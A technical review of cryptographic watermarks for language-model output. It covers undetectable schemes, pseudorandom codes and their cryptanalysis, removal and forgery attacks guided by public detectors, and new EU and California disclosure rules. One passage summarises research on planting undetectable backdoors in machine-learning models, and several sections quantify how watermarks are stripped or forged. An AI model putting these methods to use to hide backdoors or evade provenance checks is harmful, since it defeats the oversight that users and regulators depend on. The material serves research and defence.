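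Zhang and colleagues tried this attack on three watermarks for a Llama 2 model, including a green list and the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues. They chose schemes with public software and did not test the undetectable scheme from 2023. The green list's average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, well below the usual cut-off of 4. GPT-4 rated the original texts only slightly better than the altered ones, but this comparison covered only successful attacks.

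In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the two assumptions on a larger Llama model. To test whether edited texts drift away from their origin, they had the same model match each edited text to one of two possible starting texts, and gave the 53 cases it failed to stronger models. Together, the models identified the correct starting text in all 4,555 tests, even after as many as 1,000 single-word changes. The best automatic judge of quality reached an F1 score of only 77 per cent against human ratings. The attacks removed the watermark in 26 per cent of cases, falling to about 10 per cent once human reviewers excluded texts that had become worse.

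The tools of 2025 fell well short of meeting the theorem's assumptions, so these results don't contradict it. Zhang and colleagues expected the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, and the editors and judges in the 2025 test are well behind current models. The paraphrasing attacks on SynthID-Text also showed that a text can lose its watermark long before it loses all resemblance to the original, so slow drift is weak evidence that a watermark will survive.

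### Forgery and many users

Undetectability limits forgery but doesn't prevent it, because an outsider who can't learn a working copy of the rule can still reuse genuine output. The detector for excerpts flags any document that contains a long enough marked passage, even if someone pasted that passage into an otherwise human text. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) pursues the separate goal of preventing this kind of misuse, using digital signatures.

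The 2023 paper guarantees detection for a single response to a single prompt, but real users ask many questions and combine the answers. In *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach show that a guarantee for one prompt doesn't imply a guarantee for many. They describe a scheme that switches its watermark off whenever the prompt contains marked text. The scheme meets the single-prompt guarantee, but a user who feeds one answer back into the model gets an unmarked answer. Christ and Gunn suggested this example after finding an error in an earlier version of the paper.

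The 2023 scheme doesn't have this weakness. Cohen and colleagues prove that its watermark remains detectable after any number of prompts if the final text copies one stretch with enough entropy word for word from any of the answers. Like the collision bound, the proof relies on the fact that nobody can predict the serial numbers of future responses.

They also extend the scheme so that a watermark can identify the user. Each user receives a string of bits, and the provider holds two keys for each position in the string, one for 0 and one for 1. For every new block of text, the sampler picks a position at random and marks the block with the key for the user's bit at that position. Twenty bits are enough to number a million users, so the detector tries only forty keys, rather than the million it would need if each user had a separate key. The marked text remains undetectable without the keys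 because each block on its own is indistinguishable from ordinary output.

Identifying a user takes much more text than detecting a watermark, because the random choices have to cover every position. For a string of m bits, the proof requires m·(ln m + λ) intact blocks, or about 1,660 for 20 bits and λ = 80. If several users pool their answers, a longer code can still identify at least one of them without accusing anyone innocent, but the number of blocks needed then grows slightly faster than the square of the number of colluding users.

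### Secrets that users might not want

*Excuse me, sir?* (Zamir, 2024) extends the 2023 scheme to hide any message in a model's responses. Only someone with the key can read the message or distinguish these responses from ordinary ones. A user without the key couldn't tell, for example, that a response carries an identity.

A related proof covers models built to misbehave. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company can plant a hidden backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key reverse a decision by changing the application very slightly. One of their constructions works for any such model. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, so that only inputs made with the key trigger the backdoor. Without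 the key, finding even one input on which the altered model and the original differ is computationally infeasible.

The watermark affects nearly every long response but leaves no visible pattern, whereas the backdoor has no effect except on inputs that outsiders can't construct. Testing the model with more queries doesn't help detect either one. For certain simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has the complete model and its training data. They suggest measures that don't depend on finding the backdoor, such as verifying the training process or adding random noise to each input. But verification has to cover the random numbers used in training, and noise works only if the defender knows roughly how large the secret changes to the input can be.

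## Pseudorandom codes: the proof against real response lengths

The 2023 watermark is undetectable but fragile, because changing one word in the opening gives the detector the wrong serial number. To survive editing, a watermark needs redundancy, so that the detector can recognise it even when parts of it are wrong. Error-correcting codes, which engineers use to send data over noisy lines, provide redundancy by making bits depend on one another. But that dependence is a pattern that an outsider could use to find the watermark. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) therefore designed codes whose output looks like coin tosses to anyone without the key, but which the keyholder can still recognise after many bits have changed.

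### Text as a damaged codeword

Like the 2023 scheme, the new one writes each token as a string of bits and picks one bit at a time. For each response, the sampler draws a fresh codeword, a string of bits from the code, and uses its bits in place of random ones. If the model gives a 0 and a 1 equal odds, the sampler outputs the codeword's bit. If the model gives a 1 a probability of 0.3, a codeword bit of 0 always produces a 0, and a codeword bit of 1 produces a 1 in 60 per cent of cases. A 1 still appears 30 per cent of the time, and the text agrees with the codeword 80 per cent of the time. If the model gives a 1 a probability of 0.99, the agreement falls to 51 per cent.

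Every text is therefore a damaged copy of its codeword even before anyone edits it, and predictable passages are damaged most. A pseudorandom code provides a new string for each reply, so replies don't repeat as they do under the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues. These strings all share a hidden structure, so the detector doesn't have to try them one by one.

### Hidden parity checks

The structure consists of parity checks, each of which is a set of positions whose bits must add up to an even number. Suppose codewords have eight bits and the key contains three checks: positions 1, 4 and 6, positions 2, 4 and 7, and positions 3, 5 and 8. The string 10110011 passes all three. If someone flips its fourth bit, the two checks that include position 4 fail and the other passes. A random string passes each check half the time, so the detector flags a text if it passes well over half of the checks.

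A real code has thousands of checks. If a share p of the bits is wrong and each check covers t positions, a check passes with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2p)^t / 2

With a tenth of the bits wrong, a three-bit check passes 76 per cent of the time and a 14-bit check only 52 per cent. Short checks tolerate more damage, but they are also easier to find. An outsider can guess a set of positions and test whether the bits there add up to an even number in clearly more than half of a large sample of codewords. A code of 16,384 bits has about 2^39 possible three-bit checks, few enough to try them all, but about 2^86 possible seven-bit checks. Christ and Gunn let the size of the checks grow with the logarithm of the code's length. The detector still works with checks of that size, while the number of candidates grows faster than any fixed power of the length.

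### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on two assumptions about problems that researchers believe to be hard. Under these assumptions, an outsider has no cleverer method than trying every check.

Learning parity with noise concerns strings made by adding up some columns of a fixed random table, bit by bit. Given enough exact strings, a computer can quickly work out the equations they all satisfy. This method fails if a random share of the bits is flipped first. The assumption is that nobody can then efficiently tell the strings from coin tosses, even if they have the table. The encoder in Christ and Gunn's scheme flips bits in every codeword for this reason.

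The table in their scheme isn't fully random, because everything built from it has to pass the secret checks. Under the planted XOR assumption, nobody can efficiently tell a random table from one with a planted check, meaning a small set of positions whose bits always add up to an even number. The proof works if planted XOR and learning parity with noise are both hard for every efficient attacker. It also works without the planted XOR assumption if learning parity with noise is hard even for attackers who can run for on the order of 2^√n steps, where n is the length of the code in bits.

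Codewords look random even to someone who has the table, so the provider can publish the table as an encoding key. Anyone can mark text with it, but only someone with the checks can detect the mark. Christ and Gunn prove that their watermark survives random changes to any constant share below one half of the bits, which no earlier undetectable watermark did.

The exact form of the assumptions matters. An earlier version of Christ and Gunn's paper assumed that planted XOR was hard for a larger table than the proof needed. An anonymous reviewer pointed to a theorem showing that this was false, and they switched to a smaller table without losing any of their results. The 2023 watermark needs only one-way functions, but Garg, Gunn and Wang (2025) ruled out standard "black-box" derivations of a code that tolerates a constant rate of random errors from nearly all generic cryptographic tools. Such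 codes therefore probably have to rest on more specific conjectures, which need testing.

### Asymptotic and concrete security

The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that any efficient attacker's advantage eventually becomes negligible as the code gets longer. It doesn't specify how long the code has to be. Concrete security is the amount of work the best known attack requires at a particular size. Cryptographers measure it in bits, where b bits means about 2^b steps or samples, and 128 bits is a common target.

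Suppose the best attack on a code of n bits takes n^(log₂(n)/4) steps. That number grows faster than any fixed power of n, so the code is asymptotically secure. With 65,536 bits, or about 3,900 tokens at 17 bits each, the attack takes 2^64 steps. For the attack to take 2^128 steps, the code would need about 6.5 million bits, or some 380,000 tokens. A chatbot's answer is rarely that long, and the provider can't make it longer just to protect the watermark.

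The guarantee about errors is also asymptotic, so the detector can tolerate any constant share of wrong bits below one half only if the code is long enough. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, calculate that with about 131,000 bits, Christ and Gunn's detector tolerates 26 per cent wrong bits if the checks have three positions, but only 7 per cent if they have 14.

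### Attacks that start from the public key

Wang and colleagues were the first to work out the concrete security of these codes. They studied Christ and Gunn's text watermark with codes of up to 2^17 bits, enough for 4,096 tokens at a generous 32 bits each. They also studied an image watermark by Gunn, Zhao and Song that uses a similar code of 2^14 bits.

Their attacks start from the public encoding key rather than from outputs alone. The key is a table with one row for each position of the codeword, and the rows that belong to a secret check always cancel out. An attacker can look for such sets of rows by listing combinations of half the size and searching for two that match, which takes roughly the square root of the work needed to try every check. With a few recovered checks, the attacker can recognise marked outputs the same way the detector does.

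| Watermark | Positions per check | Trying every check | Finding checks from the public key | Removing the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 2^17 bits | 3 | 2^48 | 2^21 | 2^72 |
| Text, 2^17 bits | 7 | 2^107 | 2^52 | 2^74 |
| Text, 2^17 bits | 14 | 2^202 | 2^100 | 2^73 |
| Image, 2^14 bits | 3 | 2^39 | 2^22 | 2^57 |
| Image, 2^14 bits | 7 | 2^86 | 2^45 | 2^49 |

With three-bit checks, which the image scheme normally uses, detection takes about 2^22 operations, or four million. Longer checks make detection harder, but the image scheme stays below 46 bits of security at every setting Wang and colleagues examined.

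They also found a fault in how the software generates keys. When the checks are short, two rows of the public table are often identical, so two positions in every codeword carry the same bit before noise. Anyone who spots the identical rows can test whether those positions agree more often than chance. Nearly every key for the text watermark has this fault when the checks have three or four positions, but only about one in 800,000 does when they have seven.

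The figures for removal come from a different idea, in which the attacker uses the public table to work out which bits of a codeword are already wrong, then changes only bits that are still right. Random edits would sometimes repair an error by accident, but these never do, so the same number of changes adds more errors than the detector can tolerate. Longer checks hardly slow this attack on text. Even with a code of 2^24 bits, it takes at most about 2^122 steps whatever the size of the checks, so a provider who wants 128 bits of security needs a longer code. At 32 bits per token, 2^24 bits would fill more than half a million tokens, while the longest output limit Wang and colleagues considered was 32,768 tokens.

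The code therefore needs more than 2^24 bits to resist removal. To resist detection alone, checks of 15 positions and a code of about 2^20 bits would be enough, and a code of that length just fits into 32,768 tokens at 32 bits each. But such long checks leave little tolerance for errors.

Outsiders can't start these attacks if the provider keeps the encoding key private. But anyone with enough codewords can still find very short checks by trying every combination of positions. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) estimates that recovering the image scheme's key takes about n³ steps when each check has three positions and the codeword has n bits, which is 2^42 steps for 2^14 bits.

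### The text watermark in practice

Wang and colleagues also built the text watermark, apparently for the first time, on a small DeepSeek model that wrote 1,024 tokens per response. At temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, the legitimate detector found no watermark. At 1.4 it found the watermark in 60 per cent of the texts, but the texts kept switching between languages, and at 1.6 and above they were close to unreadable. Once the few uncertain bits in each 18-bit token are set, the rest are nearly certain, so the text disagrees with the codeword too often for the detector to recover anything.

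The researchers ran their text attacks at a temperature of 1.8, where the watermark was detectable. With three-bit checks, they recovered part of the secret key every time. The recovered checks identified 61 per cent of marked texts without false alarms, and the identical rows identified all of them. On images from Stable Diffusion, which stayed usable, the two methods identified 93 and 96 per cent. The text result confirms the mathematics but does not threaten any working product, because the watermark fails at ordinary temperatures even without an attacker.

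Wang and colleagues propose longer codes and larger checks. They also offer a new way to generate keys that starts from the checks and derives the table from them. This makes identical rows very unlikely but takes longer to compute. For the image scheme, they recommend deliberately adding more noise and advise against the feature that reads a hidden message back, because it works only with small checks. They suggest that a future image watermark might give up undetectability and aim only for robustness.

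None of this refutes learning parity with noise or planted XOR. Both assumptions concern how the attacker's work grows as the code and its checks get longer. The proof never covered codes with three-bit checks, and the identical rows come from a flaw in key generation. Wang and colleagues say that with large enough parameters, security again depends on the two assumptions.

### A code without a small pattern to find

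Every pseudorandom code before late 2025 hid a pattern in only about log n positions. A larger pattern would not have survived errors, but a pattern that small can be found by a search of about n^(log n) steps. Christ, Golowich and colleagues avoid this search with a code whose structure is spread over the whole codeword.

The construction starts from the Reed–Solomon code, a standard tool for storing data. The encoder picks a random polynomial with k coefficients and evaluates it at n points, using arithmetic on a finite set of q symbols. The resulting list of n values is called a codeword. When k = 2, the polynomials are straight lines, and two different lines meet at most once. In general, two different codewords have the same symbol in at most k − 1 positions. A keyholder can recover the polynomial even if many of the values are wrong.

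The key disguises the codeword by shuffling the positions and relabelling the symbols, with a separate relabelling for each position. The encoder then replaces a fixed share of the symbols with random ones. Under the permuted codes conjecture, no efficient algorithm can tell the result from random symbols without the key. All three steps are necessary, because known attacks succeed if any one is missing. Christ, Golowich and colleagues prove that the conjecture follows from an older one about "permuted puzzles" that cryptographers had used for private database searches. They also prove that, if the alphabet has a fixed size, a small set of disguised codewords, proportional in number to log n, is practically indistinguishable from random strings, even with unlimited computing time.

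A version of the watermark survives insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, even if the editor holds the key. The share of edits that the proof allows is roughly proportional to the seventh power of the entropy per token, so halving the entropy divides that share by about 128. Nobody knows how to give this code a public encoding key, so an outsider has only the outputs, and the code is therefore a closer test of what a secret sampling rule reveals.

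### Counting agreements between responses

In November, Liu and Sakzad (2026) published a keyless distinguisher for this code in *Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking*. The test separates marked from unmarked outputs without the key. It works because the shuffling and relabelling are the same for every response. If two codewords have the same symbol in some position, their disguised versions also match in the corresponding position. An outsider can count these matches without knowing what the symbols mean.

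Suppose that each response has 17 symbols from an alphabet of 16 and that k = 2. Two random strings match in two or more positions about 29 per cent of the time, whereas two different codewords without noise never do. Noise blurs the contrast, because a genuine match is visible only if the symbol survives in both responses. For long codes, Liu and Sakzad estimate the information that one pair provides as

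D ≈ (θρ⁴)^k / (2·k!)

where ρ is the share of symbols that survive and θ is n/q, usually close to 1. T responses form about T²/2 pairs, so the number of responses needed grows only with the inverse square root of D:

T ≈ 6/√D

This gives an error rate of about 0.14 per cent in either direction. For the 17-symbol code on GPT-2, the exact calculation predicts about 140 responses with k = 2, 880 with k = 3 and 6,700 with k = 4.

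A larger k makes the test take much more computation, but an efficient detector can decode only if k is at most about nρ². The length of the response limits n, and ρ falls as the model's choices become more predictable. If the average chance that sampling flips a bit exceeds about 29 per cent, no k of 2 or more is decodable, however long the response. For Llama 2 7B the average is 44.5 per cent, so the provider has to leave out the more predictable bits. Liu and Sakzad do this with a gate, which admits a bit only if its less likely value has at least a certain probability. With a gate of 0.2, Llama 2 has 1.6 usable bits per token and GPT-2 has 3.5.

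The table gives the cost of the test when the provider uses the largest k that the detector can decode. In each range, the lower cost and the longer response are for a watermark that must withstand random changes to 20 per cent of its symbols, and the other figures are for one that must withstand changes to 10 per cent.

| Model | Gate | Marked responses needed, at 300 words each | Words per response for a cost of 2^128 |
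|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.2 | 2^48 to 2^58 | 976–1,630 |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 | 2^84 to 2^105 | 458–557 |
| GPT-2 | 0.4 | 2^82 to 2^101 | 396–485 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2 | 2^29 to 2^32 | 3,493–4,423 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 2^44 to 2^53 | 1,170–1,429 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.4 | 2^35 to 2^43 | 1,011–1,247 |

With a gate of 0.2 and 300-word responses, an attacker therefore needs between 2^29 and 2^58 responses to detect the code. That is far below 2^128, but even 2^29 is more than 500 million responses, all written under one key, with about 2^57 pairs to compare. Jovanović and colleagues needed 30,000 answers to forge a green-list watermark. The permuted code falls short of the standard cryptographers set for it, but detecting it is still far harder than learning the contents of a green list.

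### What the small experiments confirm

On real text, Liu and Sakzad tested only the 17-symbol code. With 1,000 GPT-2 responses, the test separated marked from unmarked sets perfectly for k = 2 and k = 3. For k = 4, it did little better than chance with 1,000 responses but worked well with 3,000. On Llama 2, 500 responses were enough for k = 2 and nearly enough for k = 3. The measured complexity was mostly within 0.3 bits of the prediction, a factor of about 1.2.

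These experiments needed between about 2^7 and 2^13 responses. The figures for 300-word responses come from the same formulas, applied at sizes nobody could test. They assume symbols behave independently, which is only roughly true of language. The researchers used labelled samples of marked and unmarked text to calibrate the test, because real text doesn't match coin tosses exactly.

A larger advantage was that the attacker knew which bits of each response belonged to the watermark. The test compares the fifth symbol of one response with the fifth symbol of another, so the attacker must know where each symbol begins. With a gate, this depends on the model's probabilities at every step, which most chatbot users can't see. If the attacker misjudges whether one bit belongs to the watermark, every later symbol shifts and the matches become meaningless. The published requirements therefore apply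 to a well-informed outsider, and Liu and Sakzad don't estimate how much more an ordinary user would need.

They advise providers to mark longer responses and use a stricter gate. For Llama 2, raising the gate from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts the length needed for 2^128 from about 3,500–4,400 words to 1,200–1,400. They also show how to choose the symbol size, which is best when the alphabet is just large enough to use all the available bits. Reaching 2^128 this way protects against this test, but not against a better one that someone may find later. The versions of the code that survive insertions and deletions are still untested.

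Counting agreements does not refute the permuted codes conjecture either. Under the conjecture, which sets k to n^(1/5) for the Reed–Solomon code, no efficient attacker succeeds with a number of responses that grows as a fixed power of n. The number needed to count agreements grows faster than any such power, but it is very low for short codes. If half the symbols survive, the formula gives about 10,600 responses for n = 1,000, where k is 4, and 17 billion for n = 100,000, where k is 10. To reach 2^128 responses with the conjecture's k, the code would need roughly 39 million symbols. Providers can get more security from a code of the same length only by choosing a larger k, as the table assumes.

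### Codes since then

Research on these codes is moving quickly, but mostly on new constructions. Liu and Sakzad cite Miranda Christ's 2026 survey of the field, which lists attacks on permuted-code assumptions as an open problem. Liu and Sakzad's paper is the first concrete analysis of the permuted Reed–Solomon code, so the code's security estimates rest on about a month of published scrutiny.

Dyseryn, Francati and Venturi (2026), in *Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes from Distorted McEliece Assumptions*, build a code with a public encoding key from a variant of a long-studied encryption system. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) extends public-key codes to handle insertions and deletions. For images, *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) reports that a modified key-recovery attack on the sparse-check watermark lets an attacker read hidden messages about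 as accurately as the keyholder can. The paper proposes a replacement whose security depends only on the length of a master key. Some research prototypes also use pseudorandom codes. In the one that Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*, each detection key works only on certain kinds of content.

Other work gives the attacker more access than the original definition did. In *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024), Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues point out that earlier codes had no guarantee against an attacker who studies previous codewords before choosing which bits to change. They strengthen Christ and Gunn's code so that it stays hidden and robust even if the attacker can query the decoder, but for public-key codes their proof relies on an idealised random function. *Chosen Ciphertext Secure Pseudorandom Codes in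 the Standard Model* (2026) addresses the same problem without that idealisation.

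## Public detectors and what their answers give away

Most proofs about secret watermarks assume that an outsider sees only the model's text. A detector gives outsiders more information, because its answers depend on the key. New laws in Europe and California require AI companies to let other people check for their marks, so companies have to decide who may query a detector and how much it should reveal.

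### What the laws require

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. The duty began on August 2, 2026, and systems already on the market had until December 2, according to the European Commission's page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The article does not specify who must be able to run a detector.

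The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) requires companies that sign it to offer a free detector, and to open it to the general public if the public may come across the content. Companies must also watermark free-form text, meaning text outside a file such as a PDF or a web page, if it is longer than 200 tokens. Because the watermark may be less reliable in such text, they may restrict its detector to verified experts, including regulators, journalists and researchers. The code allows this restriction only until more reliable detectors become standard.

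California's SB 942 requires a public detector, but not for text. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.2*, a provider must offer a free, public tool for checking images, video and audio, though it may limit access in response to demonstrable security risks. The duty also took effect on August 2, and Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) gives the threshold as one million monthly users. The law's definition covers systems that generate text, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes, but its duties don't cover the text they write. An earlier version of the bill included text, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 942*.

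Neither set of rules therefore currently requires a company to let the public check plain text for a watermark. Mistral's detection page, which opened on December 2, is the clearest example of a text detector that anyone can use. Anthropic has a free public checker, but it reads only the signed credentials attached to files. Anthropic's text detector is still in private preview, though the company plans to widen access. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) reports that Google lets the public query its SynthID detector and has announced an interface for automated queries. The paper concerns images, so this doesn't establish that anyone can check Gemini's text. The software for SynthID-Text is public, but it can't detect Google's watermark without Google's key.

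### A yes or no, a p-value, or a score for each token

Suppose a detector checks 200-token texts for a Gumbel-max watermark. Unmarked texts score about 200 on average, and a false positive rate of one in 1,000 puts the cut-off at about 247. If the detector answers only yes or no, it gives the same answer for scores of 200 and 240, so someone editing a text can't tell whether a change has moved the score until the score crosses the cut-off.

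P-values distinguish the two texts, at about 0.5 for one and 0.004 for the other. Milis and colleagues treat a p-value as nearly equivalent to token scores, which show directly which words carry the watermark. But estimating one token's score from p-values takes at least twice as many queries, and the estimate is noisy in the middle of a text, where each token affects the scores of the tokens after it.

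### How much each answer helps an attacker

Researchers had long assumed that a public detector would make attacks easy, but Milis and colleagues were the first to measure its effect on attacks at different levels of access. Most of them work at Meta, which designed TextSeal. They watermarked answers from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, to 1,000 everyday questions. The answers averaged 360 tokens. To test forgery, they took human answers averaging 220 tokens and tried to make the detector attribute them to the model. The detector's false positive rate was one in 1,000.

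The attackers either paraphrased the whole text or changed 10 per cent of its words. Each table cell gives the percentage of successful attacks with no detector, a yes-or-no detector, and token scores, in that order. The detector used every key.

| Watermark | Removal by paraphrase | Removal by word changes | Forgery by paraphrase | Forgery by word changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, one key | 70 / 81 / 99.9 | 1.5 / 1.6 / 72 | 0.0 / 0.6 / 21 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 56 |
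| Gumbel-max, two keys (TextSeal) | 82 / 93 / 99.5 | 6.7 / 8.4 / 98 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 6.2 | 0.1 / 0.1 / 48 |
| Green list, one key | 90 / 96 / 100 | 8.6 / 11 / 16 | 0.4 / 1.1 / 79 | 0.1 / 0.5 / 1.3 |
| Green list, two keys | 95 / 99 / 100 | 34 / 40 / 99 | 0.1 / 0.9 / 39 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 1.9 |

Paraphrasing removes most watermarks even when the attacker has no access to a detector. Yes-or-no answers from a detector raise the success rate of paraphrasing by 4 to 11 percentage points, because the attacker can try several versions and stop at the first one that passes. They also let the attacker stay slightly closer to the original text. Token scores make a much bigger difference to an attacker who wants to change only a few words.

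The success of forgery depends heavily on what the detector returns. Forgery succeeds up to 79 per cent of the time when the detector returns token scores, but at most 1.1 per cent of the time when it returns only yes or no, which is close to what repeated guessing would achieve. Even guessing works eventually if the detector sets no limit on queries. At a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, someone who submitted 700 unrelated texts would have about an even chance of at least one false positive, although that text might not be worth forging.

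The scoring method probably explains why word changes can forge a Gumbel-max watermark but rarely a green-list one. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 220 tokens has about 55 green tokens and needs about 75 to be flagged. Changing a tenth of the tokens can add at most 22 green ones, so nearly every change would have to turn a non-green token green. A Gumbel-max text needs about 49 extra points to be flagged, and a single well-chosen token can add three or more.

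### Publishing one of two keys

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise in which the provider marks text with two keys but uses only one in the public detector. With TextSeal, each key carries about half the signal. The provider keeps the second key private and uses both keys for its own, more reliable detection.

The drawback is that the public gets a weaker detector. On complete answers, the public key alone detected 91 per cent of untouched watermarked texts, while the two keys together detected 98.3 per cent. On the first 100 tokens, the public key detected 25 per cent and the two keys together detected 58 per cent.

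The provider can look for signs that someone has used the public detector to guide an attack. In an untouched text, a token is equally likely to score higher under the public key or the private key. An attacker who removes the mark with the public detector's help lowers the public score more than the private one, and a forger raises the public score without changing the private one. The provider subtracts the private total from the public total and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. To do this, it randomly reverses the signs of the token-by-token differences 50,000 times and counts how often the new total is at least as extreme as the original difference.

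The next table shows how often attacks guided by token scores survived each check. The ranges cover two paraphrasing methods, and the last column shows results for attacks without a detector.

| Attack | Fools the public detector | Fools both keys | Also passes the imbalance test | Without a detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by paraphrase | 100% | 100% | 12–63% | 82% |
| Removal, 10% of words changed | 99.8% | 79% | 32% | 7% |
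| Removal, 20% of words changed | 99.9% | 99% | 3% | 27% |
| Forgery by paraphrase | 21–95% | 8–75% | 7–20% | near 0 |
| Forgery, 10% of words changed | 56% | 23% | 18% | near 0 |
| Forgery, 20% of words changed | 99% | 85% | 19% | near 0 |

The defence makes detector-guided removal less useful than plain paraphrasing, except to someone who wants to change very little. Forgery still succeeds more often than chance. The same pattern held when Milis and colleagues split the keys of a green-list watermark and of SynthID-Text. In tests on 17 languages with a fifth of the words changed, an average of 18 per cent of forgeries and 20 per cent of removals passed every check. In Hindi, where the watermark was weakest to begin with, 64 per cent of removals passed.

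False alarms are rare. When each stage is set to a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the test can still wrongly flag an unmarked text at either stage, as watermarked or as text whose watermark someone has removed. The test also wrongly labelled 0.17 per cent of 5,992 genuine watermarked texts as forged.

Attackers who know about the imbalance test do better. With continuous feedback from the public detector, their best paraphrasing attack removed the mark from 99 per cent of texts without being caught, compared with just over 80 per cent for paraphrasing without a detector. Their best forgeries made by changing words passed every check 45 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as those of attackers who ignored the test. Forgeries made by paraphrasing passed only 6 per cent of the time. The split key therefore isn't enough to make token scores or p-values safe to publish.

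A yes-or-no detector gives such attackers much less information. When they could change up to a fifth of the words, at most 16 per cent of removal attempts using the detector succeeded, compared with 26 per cent for attackers who ignored it and changed the full fifth. The attackers who used the detector stopped earlier and so changed less of the text. For the same amount of damage, they sometimes did slightly better. The imbalance test caught none of them, because blind changes weaken both keys equally. The greater sensitivity of the two keys together stopped most of them.

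For the same reason, the test misses piggybacking on a genuine text. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with two signals. One depends on a single preceding token and survives most edits. The other depends on all the preceding text, so changing one word disrupts it from that point on. If the detector finds only the first signal, it reports that the text came from the model but has been altered. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, this method caught over 66 percentage points more of the altered texts than the best single-signal watermark did.

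Milis and colleagues tried a related idea, giving the public key a longer context than the private one so that ordinary paraphrasing would also create an imbalance. Paraphrasing did create one, but the longer context reduced the provider's detection by more than the imbalance test recovered. Splitting the keys also doesn't stop a forger who learns the watermark from collected outputs, because those outputs contain both signals. Such forgeries worked with a two-token context, but at most 3 per cent succeeded with the three-token context used in the main experiments.

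### Detectors that contain no secret

Publishing the key to most watermarks would let anyone detect the mark, but also forge it. Digital signatures separate these abilities, since a private key creates a signature and a public key can only check it. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) hides such a signature in the text itself.

The model first writes an opening passage in the ordinary way. The software computes a hash of the passage, a short digest that changes if any word changes, and signs the hash with the private key. It adds error correction to the signature and disguises the bits so that they look random. To hide each bit, it resamples the next short block of tokens until a public hash of the block matches the bit, which takes two attempts on average. A reader with the public key can recover the bits from the blocks and check the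 signature against the opening.

Fairoze and colleagues prove that nobody without the private key can feasibly produce text that passes the detector, unless it contains a long enough stretch copied from genuine output. Watermarked text also can't be efficiently told apart from ordinary text without the public key, as long as each block leaves the model enough choice.

The scheme requires long outputs and is fragile. If each bit takes a block of eight tokens, a 512-bit signature, a common size, needs 4,096 tokens before any error correction. Detection is also guaranteed only if one sufficiently long stretch of text remains unchanged. Error correction can repair some blocks in which the model had too little choice, but changing one word in the opening invalidates the signature.

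An ordinary signature fails when the message changes, but a watermark should survive light editing. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* resolves this conflict with signatures that remain valid for any text close enough to the signed one. The detector accepts a text if it is close to part of a genuine response, and no efficient attacker can make it accept anything else. This holds even if the attacker has the public detection key or, in the secret-key version, can query the detector freely. People without the keys still cannot tell marked text from unmarked text.

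In this scheme, "close" means that only a limited number of symbols differ at matching positions. The proof covers substitutions but not insertions or deletions, so adding one word near the start can shift everything after it out of position. Piggybacking also remains possible, because a text with one claim reversed is still close to the original. But the scheme can recover the original passage, so a reader can compare the two versions and see what changed.

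Lee and Chang present an image watermark with a proven guarantee against removal by attackers who can query the detector. It hides its signal in the random noise from which a diffusion model generates each picture. An earlier defence disguised that signal with the same secret transformation for every image, and its proof covered attackers who saw only marked images. Lee and Chang show that attackers who can also submit a batch of queries can recover the transformation and use it against every later image.

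Their replacement adds a fresh transformation for each image and uses the permanent one only to hide the information the detector needs to find the fresh one. They prove that an efficient attacker can do no better than someone who adds random noise √2 (about 1.4) times as strong as the attacker's own changes. The result does not hold for any smaller factor.

Even with the guarantee, enough random noise will destroy the watermark. The guarantee also applies only when the attacker fixes all the queries in advance, not when each query depends on earlier answers. Lee and Chang argue that such batches are the more realistic threat, because an attacker can spread them across many accounts to avoid rate limits. Their proof measures damage as noise added to a list of numbers, which has no direct equivalent in editing a sentence, so it doesn't settle whether text detectors can be public.

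### Closed or open

Apart from the risk of attacks, one argument for closed detectors is that the public may read too much into the result. Anthropic warns that a text can carry Claude's mark because someone used Claude to proofread or translate it, and that heavily edited or very short passages may show no mark. The EU code gives low reliability as its reason for allowing restricted access to text detectors.

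A leak is also hard to undo, even with a new key, because the code requires any replacement detector to recognise text marked with the old key. If a public detector had helped someone copy the old watermark, that person's forgeries would still pass. The code encourages rate limits, but these work less well against someone with many accounts.

Fairoze and colleagues object that a closed detector forces people to trust the company that runs it. Someone who wants to know whether AI wrote a summary of their medical record may not want to send that summary to the company. In a court case about harmful text, the company may have an interest in the answer. Milis and colleagues add that much machine-written text circulates without anyone trying to disguise it. A person might want to know whether an email came from an AI agent, and a detector would work for that even if paraphrasing defeats it.

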